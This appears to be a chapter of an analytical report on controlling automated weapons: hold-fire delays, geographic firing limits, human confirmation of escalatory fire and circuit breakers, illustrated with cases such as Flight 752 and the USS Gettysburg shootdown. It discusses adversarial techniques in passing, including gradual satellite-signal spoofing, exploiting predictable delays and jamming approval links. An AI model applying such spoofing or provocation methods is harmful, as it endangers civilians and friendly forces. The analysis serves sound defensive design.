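### An hour's delay in Korea

Artillery returning fire can wait much longer. On 20 August 2015, South Korean radar detected a projectile from North Korea at about 3:52 p.m. The South had recently resumed propaganda broadcasts across the border after 11 years, and the North had threatened to attack the loudspeakers.

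The first detection was ambiguous. A defence ministry official told The Korea Times (2015) that it was probably a shell from an anti-aircraft gun, and that troops had not found where it landed. Other early reports described a rocket. NK News later identified it as a single 14.5-millimetre round, the calibre of a heavy machine gun.

At 4:12 the North fired again. NK News reported three 76.2-millimetre rounds, while Kim (2015), in *Another 48 Hours*, reported two. The rounds landed about 700 metres south of the border line. This time soldiers heard the shots and saw smoke, so the evidence no longer came only from radar.

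South Korea returned fire at 5:04, 72 minutes after the first detection and 52 minutes after the second firing. It fired 29 shells at a spot about 500 metres north of the line, according to NK News. Kim described them as warning shots aimed at an uninhabited place. The ministry first said that the shells had landed where the North had fired from, according to China Daily's *DPRK, ROK trade artillery, rocket fire at border* (2015). The North did not appear to shoot back, but it demanded that the South remove the loudspeakers within 48 hours.

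The army may have spent the hour on checks and consultation rather than following a planned delay. Either way, it gained witnesses, a better idea of what the North had fired, and time to choose a limited response. An automatic system that returned fire at every detected round might have answered one heavy machine-gun bullet with 155-millimetre shells on the gun's position within minutes, giving the North a disproportionate reply if it wanted one.

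The wait also had drawbacks. It let the North fire a second time and gave its gun crews ample time to leave. The South also didn't use the hour to evacuate residents near the border. It ordered about 2,000 of them to leave at 5:10, six minutes after its own guns had fired, when the residents were already in danger from any reply.

### An enemy who knows the delay

An enemy who learns the length of a hold-fire window can plan an attack around it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, called exploiting predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking". A fixed 20-second wait would still leave time for one shot at the supersonic missile if the radar detected it at 25 kilometres. If the missile flew lower and first appeared at 21 kilometres, the defender could wait only 19 seconds, so the interceptor would launch too late.

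That is a strong objection to a fixed wait, but the delay can vary with the threat. If the window always ended early enough to allow a second shot, it would shrink to less than six seconds for the missile at 21 kilometres, and the enemy would gain little by knowing the rule. A provocateur could still get a short wait by making a false missile appear late, so shots after a short wait need to be limited to uncrewed targets, as shots at the deadline are.

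Commanders can also adjust the delay to the level of danger. The US Army's air-defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), lets them delegate engagement authority to the leaders of small missile teams when an air battle intensifies. Delegating makes sense when most alarms are real. One US Army command shot down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months of conflict with Iran, Aviation Week reported, or almost three a day. In 2003, Patriot batteries faced about one ballistic missile every three days in a sky full of friendly aircraft, so a longer wait would have been wiser.

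Like a firing mode changed on warning, a shortened delay should expire after some hours unless a commander renews it, because a provocateur may have created the crisis that prompted it. Varying the delay by a few random seconds would make it harder for an enemy to time an attack, but the weapon would then fire some shots on less evidence.

Keeping the delay secret matters less for counterstrikes, because mobile launchers can leave within minutes however long the delay is, and fixed positions will still be there an hour later.

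## Setting geographic and cross-border firing limits

A geofence is a stored boundary outside which a weapon may not operate or fire. Checking it takes almost no time, so even a ship's gun can use one. US policy already calls for autonomous weapons to stay within the area their commanders intend, but designers still have to choose which position the boundary applies to.

### Four places a boundary can govern

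A boundary can apply to where the weapon is, where the target is, where the interceptor will meet the target, or where debris or a missed interceptor will land. Near a border, these places may be in different countries.

Suppose a battery 15 kilometres inside its own country detects a drone 5 kilometres beyond the border and approaching. If the limit applies to the battery's position, the battery can fire immediately, but if it applies to the drone's position, the battery must wait until the drone crosses the border. If the limit applies to the point of interception, the battery can launch slightly before the crossing, so that the interceptor hits the drone just inside the border. A limit on where the interceptor may land might forbid that shot, because an interceptor that missed could fly on into the neighbouring country.

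The landing place is the hardest of the four to control, and it mattered most at Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from Ukraine. On 15 November 2022, during a Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two workers at a grain-drying facility there (The Moscow Times, 2023). NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said the next day that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile fired at Russian cruise missiles, and that nothing indicated a deliberate attack (NATO, 2022).

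Polish investigators later agreed that the missile was Ukrainian. They concluded that Ukraine had launched two S-300 missiles, with a range of 75 to 90 kilometres, and that one hit its target and the other flew on into Poland, according to press reports summarised by The Kyiv Independent (2023). The stray missile should have destroyed itself in flight but did not. Kyiv denied that the missile was Ukrainian. The investigation was still on hold in October 2026 because Ukraine had not answered Polish requests for legal assistance, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Śledztwo w sprawie rakiety, która zabiła dwóch Polaków* (2026).

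If the Polish account is right, the battery was in Ukraine and its target presumably was too. A limit on the location of either one would have allowed the shot. A strict limit on where the interceptor could land would have prevented it, but would also stop any S-300 battery within 75 kilometres of the border from firing towards Poland. Lviv, about 70 kilometres from the border, would then have less protection against missiles that circle round and approach from the west. A more practical rule would let the battery fire if the interceptor had a reliable way to destroy itself after a miss.

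An interceptor can also do damage on its own side of the border. In September 2025, a missile hit a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola while the Polish military was responding to drones in Polish airspace. Prosecutors found that the military had committed no crime and closed the case a year later, according to Gruszczyńska's *Rakieta spadła i zniszczyła ich dom* (2026). Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) reported that the authorities have kept secret whether a person or the equipment was at fault.

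### Checking a position against a boundary

Many weapons would need both a keep-in zone and a keep-out zone. A keep-in zone is an area that a weapon may not leave or fire beyond, such as a circle around an air base. A keep-out zone is an area where it may not fire, such as a neighbouring country or the approach to an airport.

The software can store each zone as a list of corner points. To check whether a position is inside a zone, it draws an imaginary line from the position to a point far outside the zone and counts how often the line crosses the zone's edge. The position is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. The software then measures the distance from the position to the nearest edge and allows fire only if that distance exceeds a margin for error.

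The margin depends on how accurately the weapon knows its own position and the target's. Suppose the typical error is 10 metres in the weapon's position, 50 metres in the radar's measurement of distance, and half a degree in its measurement of direction. At a range of 20 kilometres, half a degree is about 175 metres. If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

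√(10² + 50² + 175²) ≈ 182 metres

If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a margin of three standard deviations, about 550 metres, leaves roughly a 1-in-740 chance that a target measured exactly at the margin is on the wrong side of the border. The target also moves between measurements. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 600 metres in two seconds, so if the radar data may be two seconds old, a designer might increase the margin to about 1.2 kilometres. A limit on where the interceptor meets the target needs a still larger margin, because the target may turn while the interceptor is in the air.

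A safety margin does not protect against a wrong map. An intruder who edits the stored corner points can move the border the weapon uses, so the weapon should reject any map without a valid digital signature from its own command. Where two countries dispute a border, the map also determines whose claim the weapon enforces, so a government rather than a programmer should decide which border to use.

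### When satellite navigation is jammed or falsified

A weapon that finds its position by satellite may lose the signal to a jammer or receive a false one. A false signal is more dangerous because the weapon may not detect that it is false. If a false signal made a loitering munition calculate its position as 10 kilometres farther from the border than it was, the munition could cross the border and attack while its software still placed it inside its keep-in zone. Someone could also disable a defensive weapon by sending a false signal that made its software place it outside its zone.

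The crew of an air-defence battery that stays in one place can avoid this problem by surveying the site once and then ignoring satellite signals. Ships, vehicles and drones keep moving, so their designers have to choose what happens when the signal fails.

Holding fire is safest for people across the border, but it could let an attacker disable the defence with a jammer. That risk is reasonable to accept for a counterstrike weapon, which can usually wait, but not for a gun that protects a ship from missiles.

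Inertial navigation lets the weapon keep estimating its position after it loses its positioning signal. Sensors measure each acceleration and turn, and a computer adds them up to estimate how far the weapon has moved since its last reliable position. Nobody can jam the sensors from outside, but the error in the estimate grows with time. If it grows by up to 2 kilometres an hour, a weapon that lost its signal half an hour ago should add a kilometre to its margin. A weapon 5 kilometres from the border would have no margin left after two and a half hours.

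Inertial navigation can also expose a false satellite signal, because the two positions suddenly disagree. An attacker could avoid this by shifting the false position slowly. A shift of 20 centimetres a second would move the weapon's apparent position by 720 metres in an hour, which is within the inertial system's expected error of 2 kilometres an hour.

Asking a person helps if that person has other evidence, such as a recognisable landmark or a radar bearing to a known tower. An operator who sees only the weapon's own map would approve the same mistake. Asking also takes time, so it works better against slow drones than against missiles.

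A sensible combination would let a mobile weapon use inertial navigation to intercept objects that cannot have a crew, with a growing margin for error in its position. Once that margin reached the border, the weapon would need a person's approval to intercept them. It could not attack anything across the border or on the ground until it had a reliable position.

### The modified launchers in Ukraine

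A limit on range doesn't depend on navigation. In December 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave to Ukraine so that they could not fire ATACMS, a longer-range missile. *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* (Trevithick, 2022) reports that the rockets Ukraine was already firing reach about 70 kilometres, while some versions of ATACMS reach 300. The change would have kept these launchers from firing ATACMS even if Ukraine had obtained the missiles from another country.

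Officials told the Journal that the aim was to reduce the risk of a wider war with Russia, and that some of them worried Ukraine might break its promise not to hit Russian territory with American weapons. The Pentagon would not comment on how it had configured the launchers. Trevithick suggested that it might have removed a software function or made a small physical change. He also raised the possibility of a geofence that rejected target coordinates in Russia, but had no evidence of one.

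The reported modification is therefore a limit on ammunition, and a rather blunt one, because a launcher 20 kilometres from the border could still send a rocket 50 kilometres into Russia. But falsified satellite signals could not extend the rockets' range, and a Ukrainian commander could not lift the limit during a battle. The analyst Gustav Gressel told DW that Washington could reverse the change if it wanted to.

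The limit also covered only one of Ukraine's weapons. On the day of the Journal's report, Russia said that Ukrainian drones had attacked two air bases hundreds of miles inside its territory.

### The cost of a border buffer

Suppose a town lies 30 kilometres inside the border, and its defence may not fire until a target is 10 kilometres inside. The table uses the hypothetical interceptor from earlier, which launches from the town, flies at 1 kilometre per second and must hit its target at least 2 kilometres from the town.

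| | Slow drone (0.05 km/s) | Cruise missile (0.3 km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from border to town | 600 s | 100 s |
| Time spent in the buffer | 200 s | 33 s |
| Flight left after the buffer | 400 s | 67 s |
| Time left to launch an interceptor | 358 s | 58 s |

The buffer takes up a third of the flight in both cases, which still leaves almost six minutes to stop the drone but less than one minute to stop the missile. That minute is enough for a 10-second approval, but it leaves little time to handle several missiles at once.

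For the town itself, the loss may be modest. A battery that fires, waits five seconds to see whether it missed and fires again could make six attempts at the cruise missile without the buffer and five with it, if its interceptors had enough range. The buffer also takes away no firing time while the radar could not have detected the missile anyway. If a radar at the town first detects a low missile at 25 kilometres, the buffer removes only 17 seconds of firing time.

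Designers can recover some of the lost time by applying the limit to the point where the interceptor meets the target. The interceptor takes 20 seconds to fly the 20 kilometres from the town to the edge of the buffer, so it can launch 20 seconds before the target reaches that edge. This recovers more than half of the time lost against the missile, but only a tenth of the time lost against the drone.

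People who live in the buffer face much greater risk, because the defence is not allowed to fire at anything until it has passed them. Przewodów would be inside this buffer. A government would find it hard to tell border villages that it had chosen not to protect them. A buffer that begins at the border, with a margin only for measurement error, is easier to justify.

Even a limit exactly at the border gives an attacker a safe area on the other side, where launchers can fire and reload without risk from the automatic defence. An attacker can also send drones along routes of different lengths so that they all cross the border at the same time and overload the operators.

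### European rules near Ukraine

Several NATO countries have made it easier to shoot down drones that enter their airspace. Lithuania's parliament voted in September 2025 to let the army shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace. Romania began shooting down stray drones in July 2026, after years of incursions (ABC News, *Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war after years of incursions*, 2026). Spanish F-18s have done some of the shooting (Voxeurop, *An alert every two days*, 2026). By late October, Romania had shot down five drones and Poland none, according to *România a doborât cinci drone rusești, Polonia, niciuna* (Cozmei, 2026). The Polish figure presumably leaves out September 2025, when fighters shot down drones over Poland.

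On 1 October 2026, Poland changed its rules for firing on foreign aircraft. Pilots previously had to see an object before firing at it, but may now use "positive identification", which relies on the object's speed, height and path and its failure to answer an identification signal. Deputy defence minister Cezary Tomczyk said jet drones and cruise missiles left very little time to react, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland changes rules of engagement for firing on foreign aircraft* (2026). A pilot or the operational commander can make the decision, and may use information from Ukraine, according to h.ua's *Польща спростила збиття повітряних об'єктів з 1 жовтня* (2026).

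Ukrinform reported that entry into an area closed to flights also counts as evidence of hostility. Combining location with other data in this way is useful because a lost private pilot is less likely to be in airspace that everyone knows is closed. But none of these signs proves that an object has no crew. The crewed British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 had also failed to answer an identification signal.

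The new procedures did not stop three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles from falling in Poland on 20 November. A Swedish pilot had NATO permission to shoot one down but held fire because bad weather prevented him from identifying it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Rubio says Poland could shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine* (2026). Tomczyk had described the change as applying to Polish aircraft, which may explain why the Swedish pilot still needed to identify the target.

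Poland then asked its allies to consider shooting down missiles over Ukraine. Foreign minister Radek Sikorski argued that doing so at Kyiv's request would be necessary defence, although Poland's defence ministry reported little enthusiasm in NATO (Zoria, *Poland's top diplomat calls Russian missiles near its border a direct threat*, 2026). On 2 December NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, said there was "no consensus" on whether Poland could fire without consulting its allies. Finland was open to intercepting missiles outside NATO territory, while Germany was reluctant (AsiaOne, *Rubio warns against widening the Ukraine war as Poland seeks missile shootdowns*, 2026). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Poland had a right to defend itself and would have to coordinate any fire over Ukraine with Kyiv, but warned about the war spreading.

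Two recent near misses support keeping the border as the limit for automatic fire. On 17 September 2026 a jet drone heading for Poland came down four kilometres short of the border, and on 30 November another drone came down seven kilometres short. Pilots firing over Ukraine would have shot at objects that never entered Poland. The missiles of 20 November count against that limit, because an earlier shot might have kept them out. A person can weigh such cases one at a time, with Ukraine's consent and knowledge of where Ukrainian aircraft are flying, but an automatic weapon on the Polish side would have to apply the same rule to everything that came close.

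### Border limits and provocation

A firing boundary can reduce the harm a false signal causes, but it does not detect the signal as false. A provocateur who can create a phantom missile on radar can usually make it appear to cross the border. The defence will then fire at nothing, but over its own territory, where the interceptor is less likely to hit a neighbour's aircraft or soldiers.

A border crossing also does not show who sent a weapon or whether the sender meant it to cross. More than 30 drones came down in Poland on the night of the September 2025 incursion, and some contained Polish SIM cards. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r* (2026) reports that military prosecutors found the armed forces had been entitled to fire, but closed the case because they could not identify who was responsible. Poland blames Russia, but the prosecutors were trying to identify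 individuals. An outsider who falsified the satellite signals guiding a drone might push it across a border its sender meant to avoid.

A geographic firing limit is most useful against attempts to provoke an overreaction. Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk called the November missiles a provocation, and the justice minister thought Russia was testing how Poland and NATO would respond. Russia rejected the accusations. If the missiles were meant to provoke an overreaction, a defence that could fire only over Poland would have given Russia little to exploit. Any larger response would have needed a political decision, and the allies were still discussing one 12 days later.

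### Lifting the limit for one threat

The usual reply to the drawbacks of a border limit is that a person can lift it for a particular threat. Poland did something similar on 17 September, according to Großwald's *Poland's Operational Commander Issues a Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for a Jet Drone* (2026). The operational commander authorised F-16 pilots in advance to shoot down the jet drone, but only if it crossed the border. At 500 kilometres an hour, the drone would have covered the last four kilometres in about 29 seconds, so asking for permission at the border could have used up much of the time the pilots had.

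The same method could permit a shot across the border. After checking with the neighbouring country, the commander would name one object on the radar, the area in which the weapon may hit it and the time at which the permission ends. There would often be time to do this for a slow drone, especially if a radar aircraft had detected it far beyond the border. For a cruise missile, the two governments would have to agree beforehand on who could give permission and how.

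The permission to fire must apply only to the object it was given for. When two aircraft fly close together, a radar computer may confuse them and swap their labels, and a provocateur could fly a drone near an airliner to cause this. The permission should therefore end as soon as the radar loses the object or another aircraft comes too close for the radar to tell them apart. It should never cover "all threats from the east" for the night, because a provocateur could obtain that permission by flying a few drones towards the border and turning them back.

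## Requiring human confirmation before escalatory responses

Human confirmation means that a weapon may not act until a person agrees, as when a commander lifts a border limit for one drone. Confirmation matters most before an escalatory response, one that could start or widen a war, such as a counterstrike, a shot across a border, or fire at an aircraft that may have a crew. It is the main defence against misattributed attacks and baited overreactions, which better sensors cannot prevent.

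People have confirmed responses that turned out to be terrible mistakes. Whether confirmation is worth the delay depends on what the approver knows, how long they have to decide, whether they can realistically refuse, and what the weapon does if nobody answers.

### What the approver needs

The approver needs information from outside the system that triggered the request. An officer who looks only at the radar screen that raised the alarm may notice that somebody misread it, but cannot tell whether the radar itself is wrong. A list of scheduled flights, a camera on a separate link or a telephone call to the base supposedly under attack would give the officer grounds to disagree.

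The approver also needs time to use that information. If it takes 5 seconds to read the alarm, 40 to telephone an airport and 10 to decide, the check takes 55 seconds. In the earlier time-budget example, that fits easily within the 258 seconds available for a slow drone and just fits within the 75 for a subsonic missile. A supersonic missile leaves only 24 seconds, so the approver would have to guess without finishing the check.

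Authority to refuse means the approver can say no without first asking a superior, and without being punished for an honest refusal that turns out badly. If officers have to justify refusals in writing but not approvals, most will learn to approve. The approver should also be able to choose a smaller response. An officer who believes the attack was real but thinks a protest would be the right reply cannot choose one if the only question is whether to shell the launch site.

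### When nobody answers

If nobody answers a confirmation request in time, a weapon can either fire or hold. The expected-loss rule from the first section also applies to this choice, with *p* as the probability that the response is justified when nobody has answered. A ship's gun should therefore fire by default on even slight evidence. For a counterstrike, hitting an innocent country might be 99 times as bad as waiting, in which case holding is better unless *p* is above 99 per cent.

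An opponent can jam the link between a weapon and the person who must approve its fire. If the weapon fires by default when it gets no reply, a provocateur can send a false signal and jam the link to make it shoot. If it holds fire by default, an attacker can jam the link to prevent a response. A blocked link is less of a problem for a counterstrike than for a ship's gun, because a messenger or another radio can deliver the counterstrike order an hour later.

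### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its air defences were expecting a counterattack, but the authorities had left Tehran's airspace open.

The missiles came from a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range air-defence vehicle. According to *PS752 Accident Investigation* (Civil Aviation Organization of Iran, 2020), the crew failed to realign the vehicle with north after moving it, so its display showed every object 107 degrees (105 in Iran's final report) clockwise of its true direction. The airliner was to the southeast, on a bearing of 143 degrees, but the operator saw it at 250 degrees, apparently approaching Tehran from the southwest.

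The operator detected the aircraft at 06:13:56 local time and tried to report it to a coordination centre about 25 seconds later, but the message did not get through. The operator fired twenty seconds after that and again half a minute later. Iranian procedure forbade firing if the operator could not reach the centre and had no order, but the launcher could fire without the centre's permission.

An Iranian general said afterwards that the operator had "10 seconds to decide". The official timeline gives about 45 seconds between detection and launch, though tracking the aircraft and attempting the call took up some of that time. Experts who advised the forensic team behind the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) noted that the misalignment would have changed only the aircraft's apparent direction, so its speed and climb could still have distinguished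 it from an incoming cruise missile. But the team did not know how clearly the operator's display showed changes in height. The aircraft's transponder was working throughout, but the team thought the vehicle's identification equipment might not have been able to read a civilian signal.

The Canadian team blamed the commanders more than the operator. Nine airliners had left the same airport earlier that night, four of them after the vehicle had moved, by Iran's account. Each would probably have appeared to come from the wrong direction, so the unit's commanders had several chances to notice the fault. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, and Iran had an interest in blaming one operator, so neither account is neutral. The team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without permission, but could not confirm that the operator had tried to call.

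The military had cleared the flight for departure about 20 minutes before the launch. Either the operator never received that information or it did not change the decision to launch.

A lock on the launcher that only the coordination centre could open would have saved the airliner, but it would also have disabled the vehicle whenever the link to the centre failed. Iranian officials suggested that too much network traffic might have caused the link failure in this case, and a heavy attack could easily cause another. A better lock would still let the vehicle intercept objects whose path and speed show that they carry no crew, and would block all other launches until the centre responded.

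A provocateur could deliberately recreate many of the conditions of that night. The general said that Iran's air-defence network had warned its units several times of incoming cruise missiles, although the United States launched no counterstrike. A few false warnings and a jammed link might be enough to make another frightened operator fire at the next aircraft to appear.

### The Gettysburg incident

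A cruiser with a large crew and much better equipment made a similar mistake in December 2024. The USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the carrier Harry S. Truman when it fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile reached it, and the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The ship had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis had fired at the carrier's group that night, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

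Navy investigators found that the ship's identification equipment had been failing intermittently and that the sailors on watch did not know. The Link 16 data network, which should have shown the jets' positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. Its crew believed that all friendly aircraft were back aboard the carrier, and someone labelled the two jets "unknown" rather than "friendly", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

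The captain had the authority to refuse and enough information, taken as a whole, to do so. The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong and "neither responsible nor prudent". They added that the captain had lost awareness of the situation and that the team in the ship's combat centre could not help him regain it.

Other people could have objected too. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes, meaning subordinates did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order the crew to hold fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group,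 which probably made it harder to interrupt.

The crew treated the absence of a friendly signal as evidence, when it only showed that the equipment was broken. A confirmation procedure should therefore display whether each of the approver's sources is working, and should not count an approval if the independent source has failed. It should also let anyone on the network stop an escalatory shot by voice. Some of these stops would be mistaken and might let a real missile through, so the rule is better suited to shots at aircraft that may be crewed than to last-second interceptions.

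Training alone would not have fixed the ship's equipment. The Navy found the same identification problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military accidents and failures, argued that software decisions by procurement officials and contractors also contributed to the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns.

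### One approver or two

The usual safeguard against one person's bad decision is to require a second person's approval. Suppose two officers each approve 20 per cent of mistaken requests. If their errors are independent, both approve only 4 per cent. But if half of each officer's errors come from a misleading picture that they share, both approve about 11 per cent. Many people aboard the Gettysburg were looking at the same bad picture, so another approval from the same room might have added little protection. The second approver should be somewhere else, with a different source of information.

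Two approvers are also more likely than one to refuse a justified request, and harder to reach in time. If each wrongly refuses 5 per cent of justified requests, at least one will refuse about 10 per cent of them. If each answers in time 90 per cent of the time, both do so only 81 per cent of the time. Adding a third officer raises the chance that at least two answer to 97 per cent. The third officer should vote only when one of the others cannot be reached, because letting any two of the three approve every request would raise wrong approvals from 4 per cent to about 10 per cent.

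The delay from requiring two people to approve a counterstrike is usually acceptable. One well-informed approver is probably better when deciding whether to fire on an apparent drone that may be a light aircraft, because two approvers would first need time to contact each other.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

The United States lost at least four fighters to friendly fire in two incidents during the 2026 war with Iran, and neither incident had a published final finding by 6 December. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said in a statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es on the night of 1 March, Washington time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived.

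Later reports blamed a pilot. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* says one Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles at the American jets while responding to Iranian drones, though American officials had not publicly confirmed this. If so, a person decided to fire at friendly aircraft three times in one engagement, and nobody corrected the mistake between shots.

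On 4 December an F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman after its pilot ejected safely. Two days later, in a preliminary assessment, the command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and American forces.

It is too early to say what caused either incident. But like the Gettysburg's mistake, both happened during or soon after real attacks, when people were expecting more. An adversary can create that expectation with a few cheap drones, and then only has to wait for a friendly aircraft to arrive while people still expect an attack.

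### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

In an experiment published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people trust algorithms, using about 9,000 participants in nine countries. The participants identified aircraft in an invented military scenario with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on AI might therefore lead an approver to trust the system too much.

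In May 2025, researchers gave the same kind of task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They found some evidence that the cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This is encouraging, but the cadets were future officers answering a survey about a hypothetical target, so the result is weak evidence of how a tired crew would respond after watching real missiles arrive.

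Organisations can encourage or discourage automation bias. In November 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, in which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The two services have supervised these systems differently. In 2003, Patriot crews mostly monitored an automatic procedure. The Navy has relied more on its captains and watch teams, who choose the ship's modes and firing rules beforehand and practise using them.

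CSET concluded that doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into an organisation, and that efforts to reduce it can work but do not rule out mishaps. A month later, the Gettysburg, an Aegis ship, shot down an F/A-18.

Automation bias is also hard to detect from an approver's record. Suppose a system makes 1,000 requests to fire, of which 10 are mistaken. An officer who approves all of them is right 99 per cent of the time. A more careful officer who refuses eight of the mistaken requests and, by error, 20 of the justified ones prevents eight wrong shots but is right only 97.8 per cent of the time. Commanders who rank approvers by overall accuracy will therefore promote the officer who approves everything. They should count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately, and can include known false requests in training to see who refuses them.

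### What a person can add

A person can ask who would gain from the attack. If a missile arrives from a neighbour's territory on the eve of peace talks, a radar can trace its path but can't take the talks into account. An officer or minister may suspect that somebody wants to stop the talks. The officer can also check whether the attack fits the neighbour's usual behaviour and telephone the neighbour.

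Suppose the launch point and type of missile suggest with 90 per cent confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, that a neighbour's forces fired it. The neighbour denies it, but a guilty government would almost certainly do that too, so the odds barely change. Then the neighbour offers to let inspectors visit the launch site within hours. If an innocent government would be four times as likely as a guilty one to make that offer, the odds fall to 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. Suppose the defender had instead intercepted an order to fire. If such an order was ten times as likely to exist if the neighbour was guilty than if it was innocent, the odds would have risen to 90 to 1, or 99 per cent.

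If hitting an innocent country would be 19 times as bad as leaving the attack unanswered, a counterstrike needs at least 95 per cent confidence, so an initial 90 per cent is not enough. These numbers are invented, and real officials would argue about them. But the evidence that could settle the matter either way, such as a telephone call or an intercepted order, comes from diplomacy and intelligence and arrives over hours.

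When an attacker is trying to provoke an overreaction, the approver helps by judging how much force the reply should use. The approver has to ask what the attacker hopes the defender will do next, and may decide, for example, to shoot down an attacking drone but leave its airfield alone. It helps to use separate forms for whether an attack happened, who ordered it, and how much force the reply should use. Otherwise, an officer who has just answered the first two questions confidently may carry that confidence over to the third.

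Human confirmation can still fail when the sources agree. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions might have helped, but he would still leave the decision to a person in close ground combat.

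Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean or structured airspace. That seems right for a missile skimming an empty sea. But Flight 752 was in structured airspace, and the Gettysburg was at sea. The difficulty in both cases was that friendly or civilian aircraft were flying where the defenders expected missiles.

### The case against human confirmation

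Critics argue that confirmation often becomes a formality. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that frequently stopped with unexplained error messages and the prompt "press P to proceed". Its operators got used to pressing P, sometimes hundreds of times a day. One operator repeatedly restarted the machine, unknowingly giving a patient several overdoses. An officer who receives hundreds of correct requests to fire could likewise get used to approving them.

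Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A government may also point to the approver as proof of control and so neglect safeguards that would work better.

Confirmation is also too slow in a saturation attack, since even a quick approver can handle only a few fast missiles at once. It can also introduce errors. A person misidentified flight 752, and the Vincennes crew misread correct data from their computer. Hawley, the psychologist who studied Patriot crews, described a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation, where people supervise a machine without doing enough of the work to understand it. Breaking Defense noted that the second Patriot shootdown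 of 2003 came after the Army had tried to give people more control.

These objections are convincing for intercepting fast missiles. In the example of 1,000 requests, the careful officer stops eight shots at nothing but lets 20 real missiles through. For a ship, letting those missiles through is far worse than firing eight shots at nothing, so automatic fire at objects that cannot have a crew remains the better rule.

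On the same figures, the careful officer is the better choice for counterstrikes, because the eight correct refusals may prevent attacks on people who had done nothing, while the 20 mistaken refusals usually only cause a delay. Requests for counterstrikes are also rare enough that an officer need not fall into the habit of approving them.

Aircraft that may have a crew are the hardest case. If a target is climbing, following a scheduled route or transmitting a civilian signal, a computer could check the operator's decision by blocking the launch until a second officer agrees. An attacker could imitate some of those signs to protect a cruise missile, so the defender would have to accept a somewhat greater risk of being hit.

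| Response | If nobody answers | Who confirms | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception of something that cannot have a crew | Fire at the last useful moment | Nobody, or one person with a veto | Wasted interceptors |
| Interception of something that may have a crew | Hold | One person with an independent source | A disguised missile or drone gets through |
| Shot across a border | Hold | One person in each country | The missile arrives before both answer |
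| Counterstrike on a launch site | Hold | Two people in different headquarters | The launcher escapes |
| Retaliation beyond the launch site | Hold | Political leaders | Leaders under pressure to act quickly |

Political leaders need safeguards against hasty decisions as much as launcher crews do. An officer who asks them to approve retaliation should tell them how long they can wait without losing anything. For a fixed target, that may be days.

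## Circuit breakers for automatic exchanges of fire

A circuit breaker suspends automatic fire when the rate, scale or pattern of firing crosses a threshold, and keeps it suspended until people restart it. The idea comes from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too far. If a person has to confirm every counterstrike, two automatic systems cannot keep firing back at each other on their own. A circuit breaker is a backup for when nobody has to confirm, or when the person confirming approves everything.

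### From the flash crash to "flash war"

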